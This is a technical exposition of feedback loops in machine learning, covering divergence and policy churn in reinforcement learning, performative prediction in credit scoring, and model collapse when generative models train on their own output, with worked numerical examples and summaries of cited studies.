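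Agents often need off-policy data, because a policy that always acts the same way may never discover anything better. Bertsekas (2011) notes that mixing in exploratory actions can remove the convergence guarantee unless they are rare or the method relies less on bootstrapping. In the two-state example, taking half of the target from the actual total reward would lower the multiplier from 1.098 to 0.999, just enough for convergence.

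DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games, combines all three ingredients: it estimates values with a neural network, bootstraps, and learns from a store of old experience. For stability, it computes targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which it updates only occasionally. In the two-state example, a target network would slow the divergence but not prevent it, because w would settle at 1.98 times the copied weight and the next copy would start from there. DQN still learns many games well, so the three ingredients make divergence possible but not inevitable.

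### Policies that cycle while the weights settle

An agent can improve a policy by estimating its values, switching to the greedy policy (the one whose actions look best under those estimates) and repeating. This procedure, called policy iteration, reaches an optimal policy when the values are exact, but it may cycle among several policies when the estimates use shared weights. Bertsekas first described this cycling at a workshop in 1996.

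A simplified version of his example again has two states with estimates w and 2w. In state 1 the agent can stay and earn 1, or move to state 2 and earn nothing. From state 2 it always returns, also earning nothing, so staying in state 1 is best.

With γ = 0.9, an agent that always stays learns that state 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so w = 10. But this also sets the estimate for state 2 to 20, although its true value is 9. Staying appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and moving 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the greedy policy is to move. Under that policy the agent earns nothing and w falls to 0, which makes staying look better again, so the two policies alternate forever.

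Bertsekas explains such cycles by dividing the possible weights into greedy regions, one for each policy, where a policy's region contains all the weights under which it looks best. In the example, the boundary is where 1 + 0.9w = 1.8w, at w = 1.11. Staying is greedy below that value and moving is greedy above it. The weight that describes each policy (10 for staying, 0 for moving) lies in the other policy's region, so neither policy can last.

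If the agent takes small steps and chooses its action afresh each time, w never reaches 0 or 10. It tends to rise when it is below the boundary and fall when it is above, so it hovers around 1.11. With a shrinking learning rate, w converges to 1.11 while the policy keeps switching, which is called chattering. The agent would earn about 0.47 per step instead of 1, though someone who tracked only the weight would conclude that learning had finished. The final weight would not describe the value of either policy.

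A developer therefore cannot simply keep the last policy and, as Bertsekas points out, has to test the policies that appeared during training and select one. Switching to another temporal-difference method is unlikely to help much, because the greedy regions depend only on how the estimates share weights.

The loss from cycling is bounded. If every evaluation is accurate to within δ, policy iteration eventually produces only policies within 2γδ/(1 − γ)² of the optimum. If the policy converges, the bound improves to 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is 100 times smaller at γ = 0.99. In *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Bertsekas notes that both bounds are often pessimistic in practice. He recommends aggregation, which groups similar states and solves the resulting smaller problem, because it guarantees that the policy converges. If the two states above were grouped and shared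 a single value, staying would always look better by 1, and the cycle would disappear.

It is less clear how much harm cycling does in large problems. In Tetris, temporal-difference methods with 22 hand-chosen features scored a few thousand points on average, while a random search over weights for the same features scored 600,000 to 900,000. In 2010 Bertsekas took this as a sign that policy iteration was cycling among poor policies, but in his 2011 survey he left the cause open. Policy gradient methods and approximate linear programming also scored only a few thousand with those features, so cycling may not be the whole explanation.

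Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions gradually, instead of switching to the action with the highest estimated value as greedy methods do. *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* treats many greedy methods as a limiting case of policy gradient methods, and derives an algorithm that can be set anywhere between the two.

### One update changes about a tenth of the choices

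Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that policies based on neural networks change extremely fast, even though these networks can represent values far more accurately than one weight or 22 features can. They trained two agents on 15 Atari games: DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, and a variant of R2D2, a larger agent with memory. To measure the change, they compared the greedy actions of two copies of the network, one update apart, on states from the agent's stored experience.

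A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Over the 10 million updates of a typical DQN run, this amounts to roughly a million changes per state. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, about 5% of greedy actions still changed at each update. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change 10% of the actions, and the median guess was 1,000.

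Most of the changes were not between equivalent actions, so the redundant actions that Atari agents often have do not explain most of the churn. To test whether changing data was the cause, the team trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then continued on data from a fixed policy, but churn stayed high. It also stayed high when they replaced bootstrapped targets with actual total rewards. Churn is therefore a different problem from the divergence in the two-state example, which disappears without bootstrapping.

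Churn did fall dramatically when the researchers froze most of the network and trained only a linear function on top. It also fell under a method that widens the gap between the best action's estimated value and those of the other actions. These gaps are often small. If one action is worth 10.00 and another 9.99, an error of 0.02 can reverse their order, but the agent loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong one.

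Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. In Bertsekas's terms, the weights keep crossing the boundaries between greedy regions. But they doubt that this is the cycling Bertsekas described, which arises when the estimates are too inflexible to fit the true values. Wider and deeper networks are more flexible, yet they churned more.

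They also argue that churn helps the agent explore. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time. In many games it learned just as well without them, because the changing policy already produced varied experience. Performance sometimes fell when the agent acted with the target network, whose choices changed only every 120,000 frames. When the agent used the target network and took no random actions, learning collapsed in most games.

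This shows that some change in the policy is useful, but it doesn't show that changing it by 9% per update is useful. In a further test, a separate copy of the network chose the actions, and refreshing that copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit.

### The case for reducing churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that churn harms learning because its effects compound. Churn occurs when an update to the value network also changes its estimates for states outside the current batch. Those estimates guide the policy and are used to compute later targets, so their errors carry into the next update, which adds more.

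Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the usual loss. At each step it draws a second batch of states and penalises the squared difference between the network's current estimates for those states and its estimates one update earlier. A similar penalty applies to the policy. These penalties pull the outputs back, but only towards their most recent values, so the estimates can still move over many updates.

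With CHAIN, DoubleDQN learned faster and reached higher scores on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It also helped PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, on most of the simulated robot tasks. PPO discourages large changes to the probability of an action, but it checks only the states in the current batch, so churn can push the probabilities past the intended limit in other states.

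CHAIN produced its largest gains with bigger networks. On a simulated four-legged robot, PPO with networks four times the usual width scored about 3,010 after 10 million steps, and CHAIN raised this to 4,920. On a humanoid robot, CHAIN raised the score from about 3,000 to 4,830. Performance still grew more slowly than network size, so churn is at most part of the reason large agents are hard to train.

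Tang and Berseth's results do not contradict the exploration argument, because CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it and PPO already explores by choosing its actions at random. Their tests on fixed datasets better separate exploration from churn's other effects, because an agent that collects no new data cannot benefit from exploring. Reducing policy churn improved the average score on five of six maze tasks, and so did reducing value churn, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. The algorithm in those tests trains its value network without using the policy, so the full feedback loop between the two cannot explain the gains, and churn may do harm even without that loop.

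### Continual learning

An agent that faces a sequence of tasks can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that churn gets worse as this happens. They explain the link with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that shows how strongly an update on one input changes the output for another. Each entry is the product of two gradients. In a table with two states, the matrix is

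1 0
0 1

and an update at one state leaves the other alone. For the estimates w and 2w, the gradients are 1 and 2, and the matrix is

1 2
2 4

An update at the first state now moves the second estimate twice as far as the first. The second row is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has rank one and the two estimates can't change independently. As networks lose plasticity, the rank of their kernels falls too, and an update on one input changes the outputs for more of the others.

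Tang and colleagues adapted CHAIN to this setting and tested it in 24 continual learning environments. It improved performance and beat related methods in most of them. Reducing churn also helped prevent the fall in rank, so churn seems to be partly a cause of lost plasticity, not only a symptom.

Work from 2026 tries other remedies. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* combines a fixed pathway through the network with a trainable one, so that part of the signal does not change with the weights. It describes churn as representational drift, although churn also changes the network's outputs. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies how loss of plasticity in PPO depends on σ, the spread of the random variation in its actions. One reason to expect a connection is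 that the gradient of an action's log-probability is typically proportional to 1/σ, so the same reward signal can produce larger updates as exploration narrows.

### Language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. One common method is PPO, and another is GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO generates several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value network. Because it doesn't bootstrap, the divergence in the two-state example cannot occur.

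Training can still become unstable for other reasons. The model often learns from text that slightly older weights produced, which makes the data off-policy. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Corrections for these mismatches multiply the probability ratios of successive tokens. If each ratio is off by 0.1% in the same direction, the product over 1,000 tokens is off by a factor of 2.7. If the errors are random and independent, it is typically off by only about 3%. Limiting the ratios keeps a few extreme answers from dominating an update, but it also biases the gradient.

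Churn is possible here too, since every update changes weights that all prompts share. But the experiments above used games and simulated robots, so their percentages do not apply to language models.

### What freezing the policy changes

Freezing the weights at deployment stops divergence, cycling and churn, because all three require updates. The policy then assigns the same probabilities to the same input, apart from small numerical differences.

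The choice of checkpoint still matters. Suppose two checkpoints, one update apart, choose different actions in 5% of states, as in late Atari training. If these differences were independent, the checkpoints would match throughout a 100-step episode only 0.6% of the time. Their average scores could still be almost equal, since many of the differences have little effect. A safety test of one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about how the other behaves in a particular situation, and developers should test the exact version they deploy.

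Freezing a policy also prevents the agent from correcting its errors. During training, an agent that overestimates an action tries it, receives a lower reward than expected and lowers the estimate. Schaul and colleagues describe earlier experiments that removed this feedback by training a copy of a successful agent only on data from the original. The copy's performance became unstable and sometimes collapsed. A frozen agent cannot deteriorate in that way, but it will repeat the same mistake whenever it returns to the same state.

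## Predictive models retrained on data their own decisions changed

A predictive model can change its own training data, because people act on its predictions. Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applicants. Some applicants close credit lines to look safer. Others get poor scores and pay higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. The lender retrains the model on the resulting records, and the new model changes the next year's records.

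The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a mathematical form. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In this setting, the state of the learning system is the deployed model, and one update is a complete round of retraining.

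### Stable and optimal models

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Each round of repeated retraining replaces the current model θ with the model that has the lowest average loss on D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. Such a model is a fixed point of retraining, but not necessarily a stable one in the sense used so far, because retraining may move away from it after a small push. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces.

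Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ with a biased coin example, which also applies to lending. Suppose half of the applicants have missed a payment before and half have not. Without any model, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would default. The model predicts default rates of 50 + θ and 50 − θ per cent. The lender sets interest rates based on these predictions, which widens the gap between the groups, so the actual default rates are 60 + θ/4 and 40 − θ/4 per cent.

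With squared error as the loss, each retraining replaces θ with 10 + θ/4. Starting from 0, θ goes to 10, 12.5 and 13.1, and settles at 13.3. The stable model predicts a 63.3% default rate among applicants with a missed payment, which matches their actual rate.

The optimal model has θ = 20. It predicts that 70% of applicants with a missed payment will default, although only 65% do. Its average squared error is still lower than at θ = 13.3 (0.230 against 0.232), because more extreme default rates are easier to predict. The model is optimal only in the lender's prediction error, and it causes more defaults among these applicants. A lender who retrained it would get θ = 15, and further retraining would move θ towards 13.3.

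*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which fits the current data better, from steering, which changes the data to make them easier to predict. The survey compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces give no reason to change it, even if a better model exists.

### The threshold for convergence

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three quantities:

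- **Sensitivity, ε.** If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The theorem measures the distance between datasets by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which data points must move to turn one dataset into the other.
- **Smoothness, β.** Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most β. The original theorem applies the same limit to changes in the parameters.
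- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upwards in every direction in parameter space, with a curvature of at least γ. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor in the previous section.)

If ε is below γ/β, exactly one performatively stable model exists, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the current model's distance from the stable one by at most ρ = εβ/γ.

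The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance d apart. Their datasets, A and B, differ by at most εd. At the best model for A, the average gradient on A is zero, so the average gradient on B is at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the best model for B is at most βεd/γ, or ρd, from the best model for A. One round of retraining therefore reduces the distance between the models when ρ is below 1, which makes retraining a contraction. If one of the two models is the stable one, retraining leaves it unchanged and moves the other closer to it.

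Convergence can still be slow. At ρ = 0.5, seven rounds are enough to remove 99% of the initial distance. At ρ = 0.99, it can take 459 rounds, or 459 years for a lender who retrains once a year.

### A model that predicts one number

Suppose the lender's model predicts only the average loss per loan, θ, in some unit of money. The average loss would be 1 if the model predicted zero, and each unit of predicted loss raises interest rates enough to add ε to it. The average loss is then 1 + εθ, and retraining sets θ to that value. Perdomo and colleagues use this example to show that their threshold is exact. For squared error, β = γ, so the threshold is ε = 1.

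Predictions can also be self-negating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention traffic forecasts, where a prediction of an empty road attracts drivers to it. The mean is then 1 − εθ.

| Round | 1 + 0.5θ | 1 + 1.2θ | 1 − 0.5θ | 1 − 1.2θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 26.0 | 0.67 | −2.4 |
| Fixed point | 2 | −5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

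Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by ε, just as each step on the parabola multiplied it by 1 − ηλ. At ε = 0.5 the prediction approaches 2. At ε = 1.2 it moves away from the fixed point at −5, which is performatively stable but makes no sense as a loss. At ε = 1 no fixed point exists, and the prediction rises by 1 every round.

A real loss cannot grow forever, because the lender can lose no more than it lent. If that limit is 10, the prediction at ε = 1.2 reaches 10 in the seventh round and stays there. From then on, the lender expects to lose the whole loan, charges accordingly, and loses it.

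Data that do not respond to the model make convergence easier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data is unaffected, the factor ρ shrinks to (1 − α)ρ. If a quarter of borrowers always have an average loss of 1, the rule 1 + 1.2θ becomes 1 + 0.9θ, which converges to 10 without any limit on losses. However, if outside events change the unaffected data, the stable model also changes, and retraining has to keep adjusting to it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models trained partly on their own output.

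### What goes wrong without the assumptions

Without strong convexity, even a tiny influence on the data can prevent convergence. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss yθ, with θ between −½ and ½, where deploying a model θ makes every outcome y equal to εθ. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If θ starts slightly positive, so does y, and retraining sets θ to −½. This makes y negative, so the next retraining sets θ to ½, and the sequence alternates forever for any positive ε. A kink in the loss can also prevent convergence, because a tiny change in the data can then make the gradient jump.

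A jump in people's response is probably the most common problem in practice. Suppose the lender pays for debt counselling whenever the predicted default rate is above ½, and that everyone defaults without counselling and nobody defaults with it. Any prediction up to ½ then leads to a default rate of 1, and any higher prediction leads to a rate of 0, so no stable model exists. If the first prediction is 0, retraining on the latest data gives 1, then 0, then 1, and so on.

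### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 loan records from a public Kaggle competition, about 45% of them defaults. The lender used logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights that made the loss strongly convex. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features: their use of existing credit, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. The best trade-off between a better score and the effort of changing was to shift each of these features by −ε times its weight in the model. These changes did not alter an applicant's actual chance of default.

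Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. In a version with only two features, the model oscillated when ε was large. Taking a single gradient step per deployment converged more slowly, and again only for small ε.

The theoretical threshold was much stricter than convergence in the simulation required. The penalty gave γ ≈ 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the guarantee required ε to be below about 0.027. Only the run with ε = 0.01 met this condition. None of the gradient runs met the condition for that method, yet some converged. The theorem gives a sufficient condition based on the worst case, so retraining may converge on a particular population without meeting it.

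The simulation used real applicants' records, but the researchers invented the applicants' reactions, so it provides no evidence of how strongly real borrowers respond. It also gave the lender the true outcome for every applicant. In practice, a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds this limitation to the framework.

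### Finding one stable model beyond the threshold

A stable model may still exist above the threshold. At least one exists if the parameters are bounded, the loss is convex and the data change continuously with the model. Finding one is difficult, as it is with Nash equilibria in games.

Instead of retraining repeatedly, the lender could try to solve for the stable model directly. In the example with mean 1 + 1.2θ, solving θ = 1 + 1.2θ gives −5. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that there is unlikely to be an efficient method that works in general. Once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding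 it.

The result holds even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit. At a stable point, each parameter may be at either limit or in between, which gives 3^100 combinations for 100 parameters. Once the right combination is known, finding the stable point only requires solving ordinary linear equations.

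The proof turns other hard problems into retraining problems. It starts with any rule T whose fixed points are hard to find, and constructs a population that responds to a model θ with data whose mean is (1 − s)θ + sT(θ), where s is small. Retraining then moves the model a small fraction of the way towards T(θ), and the stable models are exactly the fixed points of T. As s shrinks, the bound on ρ approaches 1, although the stable model must then be found more precisely. Efficient methods still exist if ρ exceeds 1 by a small enough amount, which depends on the required precision.

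Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a limit without relying on unproven assumptions about computation. If a method can learn about the population only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining would return, the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case. A lender could lower ρ by penalising large weights more heavily, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful stable points.

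### Why a mixture of models is easier to find

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this obstacle by letting the lender draw one of several models at random for each applicant. The mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss than the mixture on the pooled data from all the draws.

They proved that any no-regret algorithm produces such a mixture if the lender draws uniformly from all the models the algorithm has deployed. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data it receives. The pooled data from the mixture are, up to sampling error, the data the algorithm has already seen. Low regret on those data therefore means no single model would have done much better, which is the definition of a stable mixture. The argument needs no assumption about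 how people respond, because the regret guarantee holds for every possible sequence of data.

If the lender in the counselling example retrains on all past data instead of only the latest, its predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. About half the deployed models predict 0.5 and lead to defaults, while the rest predict slightly more and lead to none. The average squared error of this mixture of models approaches 0.25. The best single prediction for the pooled data, 0.5, also has an error of 0.25, so the mixture is stable in the limit.

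Retraining on only the latest data has regret. Its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 and are wrong every time, with an error of 1, while always predicting ½ would have given an error of 0.25 on the same data. An equal mixture of the model that predicts 0 and the model that predicts 1 is not stable.

The hardness result is compatible with the no-regret result because it concerns a single model, while the no-regret result concerns a mixture of models, which has to satisfy a much weaker condition. Each model in a stable mixture might change if the lender retrained it on only the data its own decisions produced. Similarly, in matching pennies, low regret made the players' average strategies converge while their actual play kept circling. Applicants face whichever model the lender draws from the mixture, so two identical applicants may receive different decisions.

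A mixture can also require many deployments. With a convex loss and gradient descent, the error after T deployments falls as 1/√T, so reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 deployments, ignoring constants. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduced the number to roughly d·ln(1/error), where d is the number of parameters. For ten parameters and the same error, that is about 46 deployments. They also showed that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model. When ρ is above 1, this can fail, as in the counselling example, where the average is close to ½ and no single model is stable.

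### How well the assumptions fit neural networks

A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, because it has flat directions. A penalty on large weights does not generally fix this. Mixtures do not fully avoid the problem either. Farina and Perdomo found a non-convex loss for which no mixture is even approximately stable.

However, applicants respond to a network's predictions, not its weights. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measured the distance between models by their predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions even when it is not in the weights. They proved that when people respond weakly enough, retraining converges to a unique set of predictions, or close to one if the network can only approximate the best predictions, although the weights need not converge.

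This result requires a stricter measure of how much the data change. The datasets that result from any two models must cover the same range of possible applicants, so the theorem does not apply when a new model leads applicants to adopt combinations of features that never occurred before. It also assumes that each round of retraining finds the best possible network, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

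Mofakhami and colleagues tested a small network with six hidden units on the same Kaggle credit data. When the lender rejected an applicant, the simulation replaced the applicant's changeable features with those of a randomly chosen applicant. A parameter δ set the minimum probability of rejection, and a larger δ made the data less sensitive to changes in the model. Retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts. It also converged with hidden layers of up to 32 units. These networks are far smaller than those in most commercial systems.

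In *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, Li and Wai studied ordinary minibatch training with a new deployment after every step. They proved that it reaches models whose average gradient, on the data that results from deploying them, is small but not necessarily zero. The remaining gradient grows with the sensitivity and the minibatch noise, and shrinks if the developer takes more training steps between deployments. A small gradient does not show that the model is the best one for its data.

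### Can anyone measure ε?

Field studies show that predictions affect outcomes, but this evidence alone doesn't measure ε. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They report that the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. If a small change in the model can move many students across the cutoff, no finite ε describes the response. They call the assumption that predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice" and cite similar evidence from medicine and online search.

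Randomised experiments can measure some of these effects directly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one that used a browser extension to estimate how strongly an online search service can steer its users. But ε is the largest response per unit of change over all pairs of models, so an experiment that compares two models gives only a lower bound on ε, while the convergence theorem needs an upper bound.

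The lender can check whether a deployed model is stable by collecting data under it, retraining, and seeing whether the new model does noticeably better on those data. Checking whether the model is optimal is much harder, because data collected under one model do not generally show what would happen under another.

The size of successive updates is a less reliable check. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice people stop retraining once the updates fall below a chosen size. After an update of 0.01, the model is about 0.01 from where it will settle if each update is half the previous one, but about 1 away if each is 99% of the previous one. The lender therefore also needs to know how quickly the updates are shrinking.

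## Generative models trained on their own output

A generative model produces new text, images or other data that resemble its training data. When its output reaches the web, developers may collect it and train the next model on it. In the purest form of this loop, each generation learns only from samples of the one before. A generative model produces the data directly, whereas the lender's model in the previous section changed its data by changing how people behaved. One update is again a complete round of training, unlike when a model with frozen weights repeatedly processes its own text.

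### The finding that began the debate

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2024), first released in 2023 as a preprint titled *The Curse of Recursion*. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model write the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the original text, and trained the next generation on the results.

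Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between at each step. On real test text, the first model had a perplexity of 34, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points over the following generations. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

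More of the generated text had a high probability under the original model, but there was also a growing tail of text that the original model would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. Rare kinds of data disappear in the early stage, and by the late stage the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* soon reported the warning that the practice could be disastrous if it continued unchecked, but added that the models would not simply stop working. In a second experiment in the research paper, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

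### A mean that wanders

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes the loop as a random walk. Suppose the original data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each model learns only the mean. The first model averages n real values. Each later model averages n samples drawn from a bell curve centred on the previous model's estimate.

Each generation adds a sampling error with variance 1/n, so after T generations the variance of the estimate is T/n. With n = 100, the first model is typically off by 0.1. After 100 generations the variance is 1, so the typical error equals one standard deviation of the original data. The variance grows by 0.01 per generation, the same rate per step as for the weight with λ = 0 in the background section. The estimate has no tendency to return to its original value, because later generations don't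 train on the original data.

A later model can be closer to the truth by luck. Xu and colleagues' formula gives this a probability of about 35% for the first model trained on synthetic data and 6% after 100 such generations, for any n.

### A variance that shrinks to zero

Xu and colleagues considered the case where the mean is fixed and each generation re-estimates the variance from n samples. They proved three results that seem to conflict. The estimate's average over many runs stays constant. Its average squared error grows over T generations as (1 + 2/n)^T − 1, without limit. In almost every run, the estimate tends to zero. The table shows the values for n = 100 and a true variance of 1.

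| Generations | Average variance | Average squared error | Median variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 6.2 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 400,000,000 | 0.00004 |

With 100 samples, an estimate of the variance is typically off by about 14%. Suppose, for simplicity, that each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.14 or 0.86, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1, so the average variance stays at 1. But a rise and a fall together multiply the variance by 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98, so a run with 50 of each ends at about 0.37. The average stays at 1 only because a few runs with many more rises than falls reach very high values. Those runs also make the squared error grow very large.

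Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with n = 100. The variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 generations and in over 70% after 500. By then the largest variance in any run was above 10,000, and that run alone accounted for most of the average squared error.

The noise has no preferred direction, yet nearly every run ends with a variance near zero, because the size of the noise depends on the current variance. The wandering mean takes steps of about 0.1 whatever its value. The variance takes steps of about 14% of its current value, so its steps become tiny near zero, and a run that gets close to zero rarely moves far from it again. At exactly zero, all samples are identical and the noise stops. No restoring force in the usual sense acts on the variance, since its average next value always equals its present one. Its logarithm, however, falls by an average of about 0.01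 per generation.

If each generation re-estimates both the mean and the variance, the mean stops moving because the variance shrinks. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the mean settles at a different random value in each run. Its squared distance from the starting value, averaged over all runs, still grows by 1/n per generation, because the rare runs with an enormous variance travel very far. That average grows as it would in an ordinary random walk, even though the mean has practically stopped in nearly every run.

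This kind of collapse is slow when there are many samples. Suresh and colleagues proved that the number of generations it takes grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation. The standard deviation typically falls to a tenth of its original value after about 460 generations with 100 samples each, or about 4.6 million generations with a million samples each.

### Rare words disappear first

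A model that counts how often each word occurs and then samples words at those rates can lose words in a similar way. If a word is missing from one generation's sample, its probability becomes zero and it never returns. Eventually only one word is left. Shumailov and colleagues note that each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share of the text. Geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe genetic drift.

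Suresh and colleagues proved that a word that occurs m times in the original text survives k generations with a probability of at least about 1 − e^(−m/k). After 100 generations, this lower bound is about 10% for a word that occurred 10 times and over 99.99% for one that occurred 1,000 times. These figures do not carry over directly to language models, because a neural network can still give some probability to a word that its latest training set lacks.

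### Larger samples, real data and old data

Drawing more samples in each generation can limit the wandering. Each generation of n samples adds 1/n to the variance, so the wandering stays bounded only if the total is finite. If n grows in proportion to the generation number t, the total still grows without limit, though very slowly, but if n grows as t^(1+s) for any positive s, the total is finite. Starting from 100 real values and using 100t² samples at generation t, the typical error never exceeds about 0.16, but the hundredth generation requires a million samples.

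Another way is to keep some real data in every training set, which supplies the restoring force that the pure loop lacks. Suppose 10 of the 100 values in each generation are new real ones and the other 90 come from the previous model. In each generation, the error in the mean shrinks by 10%, and then new noise adds 0.01 to the error's variance. The variance settles at 0.053, as it did for the weight on the parabola with a multiplier of 0.9.

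In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied a third approach, keeping all the old data and adding to it. They argued that this is closer to what happens on the web, where new text is added without replacing the old. The training sets for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third.

They compared the options in linear regression, where each model generates new labels for the next one. If synthetic data replace the old data, the test error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the test error is that of the first model multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which stays below 1.65. The middle column of the table shows the results of replacing the old data with enough synthetic data to match the accumulated total.

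| Generation | Replace | Replace, with growing samples | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Accumulating data across generations limits drift because generation i supplies only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the model only 1/i as far as it would if the model were trained on that generation alone. The model settles at a different point from where it started, as in the earlier random walk with a learning rate that falls as 1/t.

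The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose with each generation when new output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Replacing the data with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one still made the models worse, though more slowly, so dataset size does not explain the whole difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original "real" stories, so the starting data was already synthetic, but this does not affect the comparison.

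With accumulated data, the error also stayed roughly level in a model that generated molecular structures. In a model of human faces, the error kept rising slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, with a different kind of image model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. Outside the linear case, then, quality can still decline when data accumulates.

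### Small biases add up

The errors discussed so far have had no common direction. Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of estimating a mean that are equally accurate in a single generation. One averages 100 samples. The other averages 200 and always adds 1/√200, or about 0.07, to the result. After 100 generations, the first estimate has typically drifted 1 away from its starting value, in either direction, while the second has risen by about 7.

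With a bias of this kind, the sample size must grow faster than t², rather than just faster than t, to prevent collapse. If the bias does not shrink as samples get larger, no schedule for increasing the sample size will prevent collapse.

In large-scale training, bias is probably more dangerous than sampling noise. With a million samples per generation, noise moves the mean by about 0.01 over 100 generations, while a constant bias of 0.01 per generation moves it by 1.

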